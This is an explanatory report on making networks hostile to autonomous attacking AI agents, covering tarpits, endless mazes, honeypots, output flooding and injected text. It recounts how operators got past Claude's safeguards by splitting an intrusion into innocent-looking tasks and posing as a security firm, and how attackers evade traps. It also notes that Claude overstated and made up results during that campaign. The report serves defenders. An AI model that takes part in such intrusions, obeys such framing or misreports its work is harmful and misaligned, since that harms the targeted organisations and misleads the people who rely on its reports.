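# Environments made hostile to autonomous attacking agents: tarpits, honeypots, output flooding, CAPTCHAs and other gates

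## What is an autonomous attacking agent, and what can a hostile environment do to it?

An autonomous attacking agent is a language model (a program that reads text and writes more of it) that runs tools in a loop to break into a computer system, with little or no human direction. Much of the software comes from penetration testing, in which organisations pay people to attack their systems and find the weak points before real attackers do. Since 2025, spies and criminals have used this software against systems without the owners' consent.

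A hostile environment is a network or website that its owner has set up to work against such an agent. It may answer very slowly, hold fake passwords that trigger an alarm when used, or refuse to serve anyone who can't pass a test. The owner hopes the agent will run out of time or money before it succeeds, break into something worthless, or give itself away. These measures don't repair the flaw the agent is looking for, so the owner still has to do that.

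### The agent's loop

A language model on its own can't touch a network. It needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, passes back their output and sets limits on the run. Agents "run in loops", in the words of the AI developer Anthropic (2025), in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, acting and chaining tasks together with only occasional human input. One turn goes roughly like this:

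1. The harness sends the model the contents of its context window, which is the amount of text the model can take in at once. At the start that means the operator's brief and a list of tools.
2. The model picks an action and writes it out as a tool call, for instance a command or a web request.
3. The harness runs the call, usually against the target.
4. Something comes back (a web page, an error message, a list of files, or nothing at all until the harness stops waiting), and the harness adds it to the context window.
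5. The model reads the longer text and picks again. This goes on until the model reports that it has finished or the harness reaches a limit.

Decipher's news article *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) describes Microsoft's analysis of a break-in at an internet provider. The intruder used CyberStrikeAI, a penetration-testing framework that attackers have adopted. When the agent's probe of a database service failed, it altered the probe slightly, raised its waiting time from six seconds to eight, and tried again.

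The model picks its next action from text written by the operator, the target, and the model itself in earlier turns. The defender owns the target and can influence the agent through it, because the agent has no other view of the network. If a configuration file contains an administrator's password, the agent picks its next tool call as if the password were real. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) build their defence on this in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, and cite earlier experiments in which agents followed instructions slipped into tool output or clicked on deceptive pop-ups.

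The environment's influence is limited because the attacker still chooses the model, writes the brief and controls the harness, which can cut long replies short or stop waiting for slow ones. The attacker can also use the brief to warn the model about traps, as Roh and colleagues did when they told the attacking agent to be sceptical of conveniently placed shortcuts.

A lot of what the target sends never reaches the model. Roh and colleagues tested their defence on CVE-Bench, a benchmark of 40 web applications with known critical vulnerabilities and an automatic check of whether an attack succeeded. In one run, the agent sent 31,409 requests to an address that didn't exist, all within 133 seconds. No model makes over 200 decisions a second, so a program launched by the agent must have sent the requests and returned a summary of the results. If a defender filled each of those replies with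 carefully written prose, most of it would only reach a program that counts error codes.

### What the agent spends

Each turn takes time for the model to write and for the target to answer. It also uses tokens, the words or parts of words that models read and write and that providers charge for. Harnesses commonly resend the whole history at each turn, so the model reads early replies many times. If each reply is 2,000 tokens long, then after 50 replies the target has sent 100,000 tokens, but the model has read 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 2.55 million. Many providers charge less for repeated text, and a good harness trims or summarises old replies, so the actual bill grows more slowly. Some harnesses also cap the number of tool calls, and each call to a fake page leaves one fewer for the real application.

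An attacker can't regain secrecy once it is lost, and agents can be noisy enough to lose it. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert about an attack framework used in many recent intrusions, warns that the framework's traffic is noisy enough to set off alarms but that the attack may be over before defenders have organised a response. Delaying such an intruder by an hour therefore helps a lot, provided the defence responds in that time. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, recommends having systems automatically revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected machines, with staff reviewing the matter afterwards.

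### Four aims: delay, divert, detect, exclude

A defender can try to delay the agent, divert it from the real target, detect it, or exclude it. The table lists each measure under its main aim.

| Aim | Measure | How it works | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Tarpit | A service answers slowly or endlessly | Time |
| Delay | Output flooding | Replies carry far more text or work than the task needs | Tokens, room in the context window, tool calls |
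| Divert | Decoy page or service | A fake asset draws the agent away from the real one | Time, tool calls |
| Divert | Prompt injection | Text in a reply tries to make the model follow it as an instruction | Tool calls, sometimes the whole run |
| Detect | Honeypot | A fake system has no legitimate use, so any contact is suspicious | Secrecy |
| Detect | Honeytoken, or canary | A fake credential, file or record raises an alarm when someone uses it | Secrecy |
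| Exclude | Anti-automation gate | A client must pass a check before the site serves it | Access, or the price of getting it |

The best-known gate is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Other gates require a computation, a payment or proof of identity.

The rows overlap a good deal. "Decoy" covers any fake asset, including honeypots and honeytokens, and a honeypot that keeps an agent busy for an hour both delays and exposes it. Prompt injection could serve any of the four aims, depending on the instructions in the hidden text.

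Roh and colleagues' defence combines several of these. It treats any visitor who touches a fake page or fake credential as an attacker, and a router sends that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application, which returns deceptive answers after a delay of two to four seconds. The simpler version uses static deception, where the defender sets all the decoys before the attack, while the other uses adaptive deception, where a second model adds new decoys in response to what the attacker does. Because an exploit can succeed against the isolated copy without doing any harm, the key measure in such experiments is real compromise, meaning a successful attack on the genuine target rather than on a decoy or copy.

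### GTG-1002

People have also used autonomous agents to attack real systems. In the first large documented case, Anthropic noticed in mid-September 2025 that people were misusing Claude Code, its coding agent. It disclosed the campaign that November under the label GTG-1002 and attributed it, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The campaign targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

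The operators chose the targets and built a framework that split each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. Separate copies of Claude did the tasks, each of which looked innocent by itself. The operators also told the model that it was helping a legitimate security firm with defensive tests. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source ones, but the software that connected the model to them was new.

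Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with humans stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. In one sequence the agent spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it, while humans spent two to ten minutes on review, so they were supervising the attack rather than carrying it out. At its peak the operation sent thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first published "thousands of requests per second" and corrected it a day later.) Anthropic based the percentages on the pace and volume of activity it could observe on its own service, so they are rough and don't cover whatever the group was doing with other tools.

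Two details matter for anyone building traps. Claude kept structured notes in files, with the services it had discovered, the credentials it had collected and how far the attack had got, and a campaign could pick up from these after an interruption. Filling up the context window therefore doesn't wipe out what the agent has learned. (It cuts the other way as well: a fake credential that gets into the notes will probably still be there the next day.)

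Claude also overstated its results and sometimes made them up, reporting credentials that didn't work or "secret" finds that were already public, so the operators had to check everything. This makes it hard for an operator to tell a planted password from an invented one, although the checks that catch invented passwords will also catch some planted ones.

### ARTEX

GTG-1002 needed a capable group that could build its own framework, a requirement that ARTEX removed. A developer calling himself Autumn-27 released ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026 as an open-source tool for authorised security testing. A user states a goal in plain language, and a team of specialised agents turns it into commands. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the user connects one. On the attackers' installations covered by the FBI alert, the most common choice was DeepSeek's Flash family, for its abilities, its low price and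 its lack of visible guardrails once the user presents the job as penetration testing. The low price makes it harder for a defender to run up the attacker's bill.

Spies and thieves were both using ARTEX by late August, according to Roh and colleagues. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) covers a campaign against financial institutions. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) dates the breaches to late September and early October. The attackers took personal data on about 67,000 people, according to the FBI. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes how Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese government, used ARTEX and abused a backup service from the IT company ConnectWise to reach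 that company's customers. By late November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) had named six groups, including Storm-0940, that were using the framework to speed up work they already did.

The developer withdrew ARTEX on October 8, but this made little difference because copies and a commercial version were already circulating. In early November, researchers counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles exposed on the internet. *ARTEX and Friends* (Google, 2026) describes ARTEX as one of several such frameworks. It notes that, as recently as its September report, Google had seen only the more forward-leaning attackers begin to move from prompting chatbots to running agents.

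In several cases Storm-0940 went from first targeting an organisation to privileged access in under three hours, as Greig (2026) reported in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*. But Microsoft said most of the group's targeting failed. The ConnectWise incident involved 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, and nearly 98% of the activity consisted of lockouts, which close an account after too many wrong guesses. The FBI's alert originally reported "access to" more than 2,250 customer environments, but the phrase is "attempted sign-ins" in the copy that ran six days later as JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026). The headline numbers therefore need some care, though the speed is real. Neither case gives the share of all attacks that comes from agents, for which honeypot logs are a better source.

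### How agents differ from scripts and from people

Automated attacks are much older than language models. A script follows steps that its author fixed in advance. It can branch only on replies the author foresaw, and it can't understand a paragraph of prose on a web page, whereas an agent can. During the break-in at the internet provider, direct connections out of the network failed. That would have stopped a script, but the operation turned a neighbouring server into a relay within minutes, which took the agent a few turns.

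Defenders can exploit this same ability to read and adapt. The FBI lists rapid changes to failed requests and the use of newly discovered credentials among the signs of an agent at work. A honeytoken, such as a fake password, relies on the attacker using credentials it discovers, so a script that wasn't written to look for passwords will miss it.

Compared with human intruders, however, agents are fast. They work nights and holidays, as Microsoft pointed out, and try several ways in at once. At the internet provider, the intruder collected data, spread to other servers and built the relay in overlapping stages. The intruder was querying subscriber records within seven minutes of the first recovered command and had planted control software on three more servers within thirteen. Chee (2026), in *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*, cites a case from the security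 firm Palo Alto Networks in which an attacker's AI breached a company network in under 10 hours, where several people would have needed about two weeks.

A person stuck on a slow server eventually gives up, but an agent carries on until a limit in its harness stops it. If ten other branches of the attack are running, one stuck branch may hardly matter. Tarpits that relied on human impatience therefore have to rely on the agent's budgets and timeouts, which the attacker can change.

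Schneier, Adkins and Evron (2025) argue in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that agents are worth using if they outperform people in just one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication. Their sophistication was still uneven in August 2026, when the security firm Ensign InfoSecurity published tests of ten frontier models. All ten broke into the test system, which Ensign called a trivial task, but at least half struggled to consistently steal log-in details and move between machines. Those later stages happen inside the defender's network, where the defender can control most of the replies an agent receives.

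## How do tarpits and endless mazes slow an agent down?

A defender can slow an agent down by sending replies very slowly, as a tarpit does, or by always giving it something more to fetch, as an endless maze does. Network administrators have used tarpits since 2001, first against worms and later against password-guessing scripts. Website owners began building endless mazes against AI companies' crawlers, and researchers have adapted both ideas for use against language models. Many of the tools combine the two, which makes it hard to tell which one is slowing the agent.

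### Holding connections open

Tom Liston wrote LaBrea in August 2001, while the Code Red worm was constantly scanning his network. He used only 20 to 30% of his internet addresses, so anything that contacted the others was almost certainly hostile. He explains the method in *Tom Liston talks about LaBrea*. When the network's router looks for the machine that owns an address and gets no reply for a few seconds, LaBrea claims the address. When the worm tries to open a connection to it, LaBrea accepts and ignores everything that follows. The worm's computer waits on what looks like a good connection until its own timeout expires.

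Liston's announcement, which Blanchard (2001) quoted in the mailing-list reply *RE: LaBrea tarpit info and URL*, gave figures for a ten-minute sample. Fifty unused addresses drew 54 connections. LaBrea, running on an old Pentium without a hard disk, held each one for an average of 1 minute 41 seconds, or about an hour and a half of scanning time in total. Code Red ran on Windows NT, which gives up on connections early, but a scanner running on Linux stayed connected for 24 minutes. LaBrea also limited the scanner to sending 10 bytes at a time, and received only 170 bytes from it in those 24 minutes.

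Endlessh uses a similar method against programs that guess passwords for SSH, the standard protocol for remote logins. Before the two sides set up encryption, each sends a line naming its software version. *Endlessh* (2019) explains that the standard lets a server send any number of other lines first. The program sends random lines very slowly and never sends its version. According to its manual page, Debian's *ENDLESSH(1)*, this can hold each client for hours or even days. Endlessh uses very little computing power, since one small program can hold many clients at once and never has to encrypt anything. The operator moves the real SSH server to another port.

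A tarpit may hold connections for more time in total if it replies after a shorter delay. For *StallGrid* (2026), Cordeiro, Andersen and Vasilomanolakis ran five tarpits that imitated industrial control equipment on the open internet for 24 days. Three of them used Modbus, a protocol with standard replies meaning "accepted, but this will take a long time" and "busy, try again later". They sent only these replies, two of them after a pause of 1.5 seconds and the third after 3 seconds. Common scanning tools stop waiting after about 2 seconds. While all five tarpits were running, the two with the 1.5-second pause held connections for totals of 563 and 578 hours, and the one with the 3-second pause held them for 321 hours.

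Those totals probably overstate how long the tarpits delayed attackers. The median Modbus connection lasted 10 seconds and the mean was 24 to 36 minutes, so a few very long sessions account for most of the hours. Many of the longest ended after a little over two hours, which matches a default setting for checking whether an idle connection is still alive. A program may have abandoned such a connection without closing it, in which case the program wasn't waiting on it. Each tarpit also had its own address, which may attract its own mix of scanners, and Cordeiro and colleagues ran no ordinary server for comparison.

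### Mazes for crawlers

A web crawler downloads a page, collects its links and downloads the linked pages in turn. *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*, from 404 Media, describes Nepenthes, a program released in January 2025 by a developer using the name Aaron B. Its pages load slowly on purpose and link to more pages of the same kind, which the program generates as the crawler requests them. Aaron B reported millions of hits from crawlers. The maze also uses the owner's computing power and bandwidth, and Aaron B recommended the more aggressive way of using it to people with "horsepower and bandwidth to burn".

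A maze doesn't have to serve its pages slowly. Iocaine, modelled on Nepenthes, only generates garbage and leaves any delay to the web server in front of it. The web infrastructure company Cloudflare took a similar approach with AI Labyrinth, announced in *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025). Cloudflare generates the maze's pages in advance with a language model and stores them, so serving one takes little work. Links to the pages are invisible to people and appear only in pages sent to suspected bots. Cloudflare treats any visitor that goes four links deep as very likely a bot and uses the record of its visit to recognise it elsewhere, so the maze is also a honeypot. The company still offered it in August 2026, according to its documentation page *AI Labyrinth*.

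*Feeding the Crawlers* (Silvers, 2026) describes a website for a fictitious company with tens of billions of possible pages, which neither blocked nor throttled any visitor. The server computed each page from its address, so it stored no pages, and it answered in about 10 milliseconds. In five months it served a billion requests, almost all for different pages, with peaks of around 1,500 a second. At one point the crawler for Alibaba's Qwen models overwhelmed it. This traffic used the crawlers' resources, but also those of whoever supplied the server and the bandwidth. A maze that takes 3 seconds to serve each page puts less load on its owner's server, because one connection can fetch at most 20 pages a minute.

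Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, found that some output from tools of this kind remained in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and that one Nepenthes page remained in FineWeb, a dataset for training language models. A crawler's job is to collect as much as it can, so another page always counts as progress, but an attacking agent needs only one way in and could in principle notice that it isn't getting anywhere.

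### The endless file tree

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) tests whether an endless maze slows an agent down. Its defence, Mantis, starts with a decoy service that has an easily exploited flaw. Once an agent exploits the flaw, Mantis steers it to a fake file server. Each time the agent opens a folder there, Mantis creates new subfolders inside it, so the tree never ends. The subfolders' names suggest database backups, certificates or stored passwords. The server accepts only a few simple commands, so the agent can't search everything at once and has to list one folder after another. Mantis can also put thousands of subfolders in each listing, which raises the attacker's bill for tokens.

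Pasquini and colleagues ran three attacking agents, using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against three very easy practice machines. Without Mantis, an agent needed about six actions on average to break in. In 143 of 150 runs with the file tree in place, agents went deeper into it at every step until they reached their limit of 30 rounds. They broke into the real machine in five runs.

A careful programmer gives a script a depth limit, say ten folders, and the script stops there whatever the next folder is called. A language model has no such limit unless the harness sets one. It chooses its next action based on the text in its context, and a folder that appears to be full of passwords will usually look more promising than turning back, however deep the model has already gone. If the harness trims old replies to save tokens, the model also loses some of the evidence that it has been doing the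 same thing for an hour.

That explanation is plausible, but Mantis doesn't test it in isolation. Every folder listing also carried a hidden instruction telling the model to keep exploring, so the models may have persisted partly because they were following it. The models also date from 2024, and 30 rounds is too few to show that an agent would stay trapped indefinitely.

An agent's ability to judge what it reads can also get it out of a trap. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) points out that a fixed attack sequence may carry on despite signs that a machine is a decoy, whereas an agent can take those signs into account and decide to stop using its budget on the machine. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted 13 fixed lures for agents running newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The agents dropped five of the lures after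 one or two checks.

A maze that resembles the real site can hold current agents, at least for a while. In *WebMaze*, Zeng, Luo and Li (2026) built mazes that copied the layout and style of the site they protected and added no delay. They tested three scanners driven by language models on 12 web applications. The models were GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the latter from the family that ARTEX's criminal users most often chose. On average, 93.0% of the distinct pages a scanner requested were decoys. When Zeng and colleagues told the scanners about the maze and instructed them to avoid it, the averages still ranged from 85.6% to 94.8%, depending on the scanner and model.

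Part of that share has little to do with the model's judgement. Two of the scanners try addresses from a fixed list, so they can enter the maze without following a link. A site with many more decoys than real pages would also produce a high share even with a scanner that chose pages at random. Each run ended after 20 minutes or 100 rounds, so the runs don't show whether the scanners would have left eventually.

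### What a delay adds up to

If a server delays each of n requests by d seconds, an agent that sends them one at a time loses n × d seconds. If the attacker splits the requests evenly among k agents running in parallel, the attack takes only n × d / k seconds longer. For example, with 400 requests and a 3-second delay, a single agent loses 20 minutes, while 20 agents running in parallel lose one minute each.

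Few attacks split that neatly, because some steps have to wait for others. An agent can't read a private page before it has logged in. If s of the n requests must happen in order and the rest can run in parallel, the added time is s × d + (n − s) × d / k. With 100 of the 400 requests in order, twenty agents lose 300 seconds on those and 45 on the others, which makes 5 minutes 45 seconds. Delay therefore hurts most in long chains of dependent steps, and least in bulk guessing, where adding workers is easy. (In the CVE-Bench run with 31,409 requests, a 3-second delay would have cost a single worker 26 hours but 200 workers only about eight minutes.)

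Dividing by k also assumes that the server delays each request separately. If it puts all of one visitor's requests in a single queue, extra workers save the attacker no time unless the attacker spreads the workers over several addresses.

A 20-minute delay changes the outcome only if the defender would otherwise have responded too late, and by less than 20 minutes. The intruder at the internet provider reached subscriber records within seven minutes. If the provider had used a system that took 15 minutes to spot the intruder and lock it out, a 20-minute delay would have saved the records, but a one-minute delay would not. The 20 minutes wouldn't have helped if the alarm had gone to someone who started work eight hours later, and the tarpit wouldn't have been needed if the system could lock the intruder out in one minute.

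A tarpit is therefore much more useful when it also raises an alarm. LaBrea can do this with few false alarms, because legitimate users have no reason to contact an unused address. Using up the time limit in the attacker's harness is less dependable, since the attacker can raise the limit or restart the agent from its notes.

### How an attacker can respond

The attacker's simplest countermeasure is a shorter timeout. A tool that stops waiting after 2 seconds loses only 2 seconds to each tarpit, however long the tarpit could hold it, which is probably one reason why the 1.5-second pause did better than the 3-second one. But a short timeout also drops genuine services that are slow. The attacker loses nothing by abandoning a decoy, but if the delayed server is the real target, giving up on it is what the defender wanted. Agents also don't always choose the shorter wait. The one at the internet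 provider waited longer after its probe failed.

The attacker's second option is to run agents in parallel, which costs little with a cheap model. More agents make more noise, though, so an attacker who runs twenty to recover 19 minutes may also be noticed sooner.

An attacker can counter mazes by adding loop detection to the harness, which can count how deep the agent has gone, cap the number of pages per site, or compare new pages with old ones and stop when they differ only in their filler. None of this needs a clever model. 404 Media reported that a self-described head of an AI company said Nepenthes was easy to avoid, and that Aaron B replied, citing several million lines of server logs, that even Google's crawler had failed to avoid it. They could both be right. Millions of wasted downloads matter little to the owner of a large crawler, who therefore has little reason to fix the problem,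 but an attacker who pays for every turn has more reason to fix it. Cloudflare already acknowledges that bots look for hidden links.

Attackers can also recognise tarpits, because a tarpit has to repeat the same stalling behaviour to work. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a scanner called Degreaser, which detects LaBrea-style tarpits across the internet from quirks in their traffic, and another survey that recognised up to 92% of industrial decoys in some categories. An attacker can run such a check before sending an agent into the network.

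### The missing experiment

No published study appears to isolate the effect of delay alone on current attacking agents. Cordeiro and colleagues varied the delay, but they tested it on whatever scanners connected and couldn't tell which, if any, used a language model. Roh and colleagues' defence includes a pause, but only alongside deceptive answers. The "Delay" score in *AgentSnare* is the share of an agent's tool calls that went to decoys (49.9% on average), not a measure of time. *ChronosAttack* (2026) delays tool results without altering them, but it tests whether their order of arrival changes an agent's decision.

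The closest evidence comes from *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026), which measured how much time and how many tokens eight attacking agents used under different defences. A plain decoy that always returned the same false reply made the agents use more of both. They still broke into the real application in 44 of 48 runs, compared with 46 of 48 with no defence.

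## Can flooding an agent with output or work exhaust it?

Flooding an agent with text makes an attack more expensive but rarely stops it, because a good harness limits how much of the text reaches the model. Pointless work, such as an encrypted file that takes a long time to crack, can delay an agent longer. Most of the evidence comes from Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, which tested both kinds of trap in October 2026. One of its most effective traps led several models to give up early rather than exhausting them.

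### When a reply is too long

Suppose an agent asks a server for a list of users and gets back a million words. A well-built harness shows the model only the beginning, or the beginning and the end, with a note that the rest was cut. It often saves the full reply in a file that the agent can search. If the harness has no such limit and the reply is larger than the context window, the model's provider will normally reject the request, and the run stops unless the harness can remove the reply. A single enormous reply therefore seriously disrupts an agent only if its harness is badly built. With a better harness, the reply may still hide useful information, such as a real password on line 9,000 of a file, which the harness would cut.

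Many replies of moderate length are harder to handle, because each one is under the limit. They pile up until the context window is nearly full, and the harness then has to drop the oldest text or have the model summarise it. Either way, the agent can lose an earlier finding. A summary might record that a server runs outdated software but not which server, so the agent has to look for it again.

The agent can recover if it keeps notes outside the context window, as Claude did in the GTG-1002 campaign. Frameworks such as ARTEX also divide the work among several agents, each with its own context, so a flood that fills one agent's window does not fill the others. A model writing a summary will tend to drop obvious filler and keep whatever looks like a finding, so plausible false leads are probably more useful to a defender than noise.

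### What the text costs

Because the harness resends earlier replies at every turn, the bill grows faster than the number of calls. If each of n calls returns r tokens, the total number of input tokens is

r × (1 + 2 + … + n) = r × n(n + 1)/2

so doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the bill. With r = 2,000 and n = 100, the model reads 10.1 million tokens. The server has sent only 200,000 of them, which is less than a megabyte of text. (The formula leaves out the operator's brief and the model's own writing, which the harness also resends.)

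Prices differ a lot between models, so the table below uses a round figure of $1 per million input tokens, which the reader can scale. It also assumes the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for text it has recently processed, a discount known as prompt caching.

| What the harness does | Input tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Resends everything, no caching | 10.1 million | $10.10 |
| Resends everything, with caching | 10.1 million | $1.19 |
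| Cuts each reply to 500 tokens, no caching | 2.5 million | $2.53 |
| Cuts each reply to 500 tokens, with caching | 2.5 million | $0.30 |
| Keeps only the last ten replies, no caching | 1.9 million | $1.91 |

With caching alone, the attacker pays full price for the 200,000 new tokens ($0.20) and a tenth of that price for the other 9.9 million ($0.99). Cutting the replies as well lowers the bill to $0.30, about 1/34 of the original. Keeping only the last ten replies saves less than one might expect, because caching usually requires the text to stay the same from the beginning, and a harness that drops the oldest reply every turn keeps changing the beginning.

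The context window also limits the bill. In this example, the history would fill a 200,000-token window by the last call. After that, no turn can cost more than the price of one full window, so the bill grows in proportion to the number of turns rather than its square.

Research on protecting ordinary businesses' agents from this kind of drain reports much larger multiples. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement of up to 658 times the normal cost per query. Such a multiple depends heavily on the normal cost. An ordinary query may cost a fraction of a cent, whereas a penetration test already involves dozens of calls before anyone interferes with it.

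Besides oversized replies and text that stays in the context, Chen and colleagues describe draining an agent by returning errors that keep it retrying. Retrying makes the model write as well as read, and providers generally charge several times more for text a model writes than for text it reads. Giving the agent work should therefore raise the attacker's bill more than just giving it text to read.

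### Tracebit's experiment

Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) is the largest published test of this idea. Tracebit calls its traps "Context Bombs". It first used the name for short strings that trigger a model's safety refusals, and now also uses it for traps that waste an agent's effort or mislead it.

Each agent had two hours to work and started with a weak account in a simulated company's environment on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, which contained real vulnerabilities. Tracebit counted how many of nine objectives the agent reached. These covered reading protected data, running code and gaining higher privileges. Environments in the same test range normally have about 300 resources each, and Tracebit finds that an agent takes 15 to 20 minutes to fully compromise an environment with no deception.

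Tracebit tested seven models: OpenAI's Astra and GPT-5.6 Cyber, Anthropic's Opus, and the Chinese models GLM 5.3, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek. Each model made about ten runs in the baseline environment, about ten against each of nine techniques, and about ten against all nine together, for a total of 773 completed runs. The baseline already contained ordinary canaries, so the results show what the new traps added. Tracebit left out runs that ended in a refusal, a block by the provider or a technical failure. Counting those runs would have made the traps look more effective than they were.

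Four of the traps show the range of methods:

- An endless API (an interface that programs query) kept returning further pages of results. In one run it produced 825 pages from the same six fragments.
- A slow recovery service made the agent wait and retry.
- Encryption that the agent really could crack, in stages, kept it busy with genuine computing work.
- A fake penetration-test report listed resources that were truly vulnerable and labelled them as canaries.

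With all nine traps in place, far fewer agents succeeded.

| Measure | Baseline | All nine traps |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached an objective | 70 of 71 | 13 of 70 |
| Runs that reached one within five minutes | 41 of 71 | 0 of 70 |
| Average objectives per run | 2.48 | 0.23 |
| Model spending per objective (six models) | $1.33 | $31.10 |

The last row leaves out GPT-5.6 Cyber, for which Tracebit had incomplete cost records.

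#### Money

Townsend (2026), in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, reported the rise in spending as a 23-fold increase in the cost of a successful attack. That is accurate if each objective counts as a success, but it's easy to misread as a 23-fold increase in the attacker's bill. Multiplying spending per objective by objectives per run gives a bill of roughly $3 for a baseline run and $7 or $8 for a run with the traps. The bill slightly more than doubled, and the rest of the increase came from the agent completing only about a tenth as many objectives per run.

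Spending per run rose by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9, depending on the model. Astra had the largest increase, from $5.55 to $21.77. An attacker who wants one bank's customer records won't care about an extra $16. One who attacks ten thousand organisations indiscriminately would pay perhaps $40,000 or $50,000 more at the average rate, and would probably mind the failed break-ins more than the money. Tracebit points out that some attackers have plenty of time and money, and concludes that the traps are most valuable when they stop the agent from reaching its goal.

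#### Time

Running time rose more than spending did, increasing by a factor of 2.8 to 8.9 depending on the model. This may be because the agents spent much of the extra time waiting for slow services or running programs, neither of which uses many tokens. Cracking encryption, for instance, mostly uses the attacker's processor.

The encryption trap also gives the clearest example of a defense that delays an agent without stopping it. GLM succeeded in all ten baseline runs and all ten runs with the trap, but its average time to reach the first objective rose from 4.0 to 31.2 minutes, which gave the defender another 27 minutes to respond. Because every run succeeded, the averages aren't biased by the exclusion of failed runs.

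Agents sometimes seemed to understand what was happening. GLM identified the API in the 825-page run as effectively endless. In another trap, which Tracebit calls HTTP parser pressure, GLM wrote, "The treadmill MUST end somewhere." GPT-5.6 Cyber reached an objective in only four of its ten runs against the same trap, compared with at least nine in the baseline.

The traps greatly slowed Astra, the strongest performer in the test, but usually failed to keep it out. Its runs averaged 81 minutes with all nine traps and 9 minutes at baseline. Tracebit timed each run to its end, so the 81 minutes include some time after Astra had already succeeded. With the traps, Astra reached 1.1 objectives per run instead of 2.4, but it still reached at least one objective in eight runs out of ten.

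#### The fake report

The report alone had a different effect, cutting the number of successful runs by GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. Some of these agents believed the warnings and stopped early, leaving vulnerable targets untouched. With all nine traps combined, the same four models succeeded in 0 of 40 runs, so the report could account for nearly all of the effect on them. The other three models reached an objective in all 31 baseline runs and in 13 of 30 runs with the combined traps.

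An agent that stops early isn't exhausted, and may well spend less than it would have on a successful attack. Spending didn't track protection in *AgentTrap* either. The plain decoy made the agents spend more but barely reduced break-ins. The adaptive version by Wang and colleagues reduced successful runs further, to 38 of 48, but didn't consistently make the agents spend the most. It was meant more to lead them elsewhere than to keep them busy.

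The report also backfired in one respect, because Astra reached its objectives sooner with it than without it. Tracebit doesn't establish why. This may be because the report named real weak points, which gave a model that doubted or tested the labels a list of places to look. A defender who copied this trap on a live network would give sceptical attackers a list of that network's real weak points.

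#### The same traps against ARTEX

Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries*, published in November 2026, describes a follow-up with AntiFox, a modified copy of ARTEX. The agents reached an objective in 58 of 60 runs without canaries or other traps, and in 11 of 59 with all nine traps. Splitting the work among several agents therefore didn't defeat the traps, though one might expect it to help against those that only waste time.

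The results for individual models changed considerably. Astra, which had got past the traps in eight of ten runs in October, failed in all ten. GLM went from two successes in ten runs to five in nine, which could be chance with so few runs, but Astra's drop is too large to be chance. The harness therefore seems to matter a great deal, and a ranking of models by their resistance to traps may be a poor guide to how the same models behave in another framework.

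A company with a product to sell ran both experiments in its own simulated environment. The counts are clear enough to show that the traps affected the agents there, but not how large the effect would be on a real network, where the defender can't design the targets and the traps together.

### Making a model overthink

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and providers charge for the reasoning as output. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such models may write long, repetitive reasoning even for a sum like 2 + 3. Researchers have found several ways to lengthen this reasoning deliberately, which could in principle let a defender exhaust an agent without sending it much text.

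Most of these methods need access that a defender doesn't have. Some require retraining the attacker's model. *POT* (2025) adds short phrases to the user's question, for example through a malicious browser extension, but a defender can't control what an attacker types. *CODE* (2026) needs no access to the model. It plants contradictions in documents that the model retrieves while answering. This is closer to the defender's situation, because an attacking agent also reads documents that somebody else controls.

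Contradictions may work because of how developers train models. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) suggests that training may reward a model for writing more and rechecking itself when it is uncertain. If so, two configuration files that disagree about where the database is could use up more of an agent's resources than a very long but consistent file. As a remedy, the paper proposes training models on incomplete or contradictory premises until they learn to ask or abstain. Developers have good reason to do this for ordinary customers, but it would also help attackers who use the models.

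The methods are also meant to leave the agent's work intact, which doesn't suit a defender. *POT* tries to lengthen the model's reasoning without changing its answer. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026), which uses a manipulated tool to draw an agent into long chains of calls, checks whether the agent still completes its task. A thief who wants to drain a company's account unnoticed needs the company's agent to keep working. If a defender used these methods unaltered, the attacker would pay more, but the attacking agent would still find the flaw.

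All of this work treats overthinking as a threat to legitimate users, and none of it tests the method on an attacking agent. Among defences, *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) comes closest, with traps that exploit models' limited memory, the way they split text into tokens, and their tendency to get stuck in loops. But a loop mostly adds turns, whereas an overthinking attack makes each turn longer, so a defender can't assume that evidence for one applies to the other.

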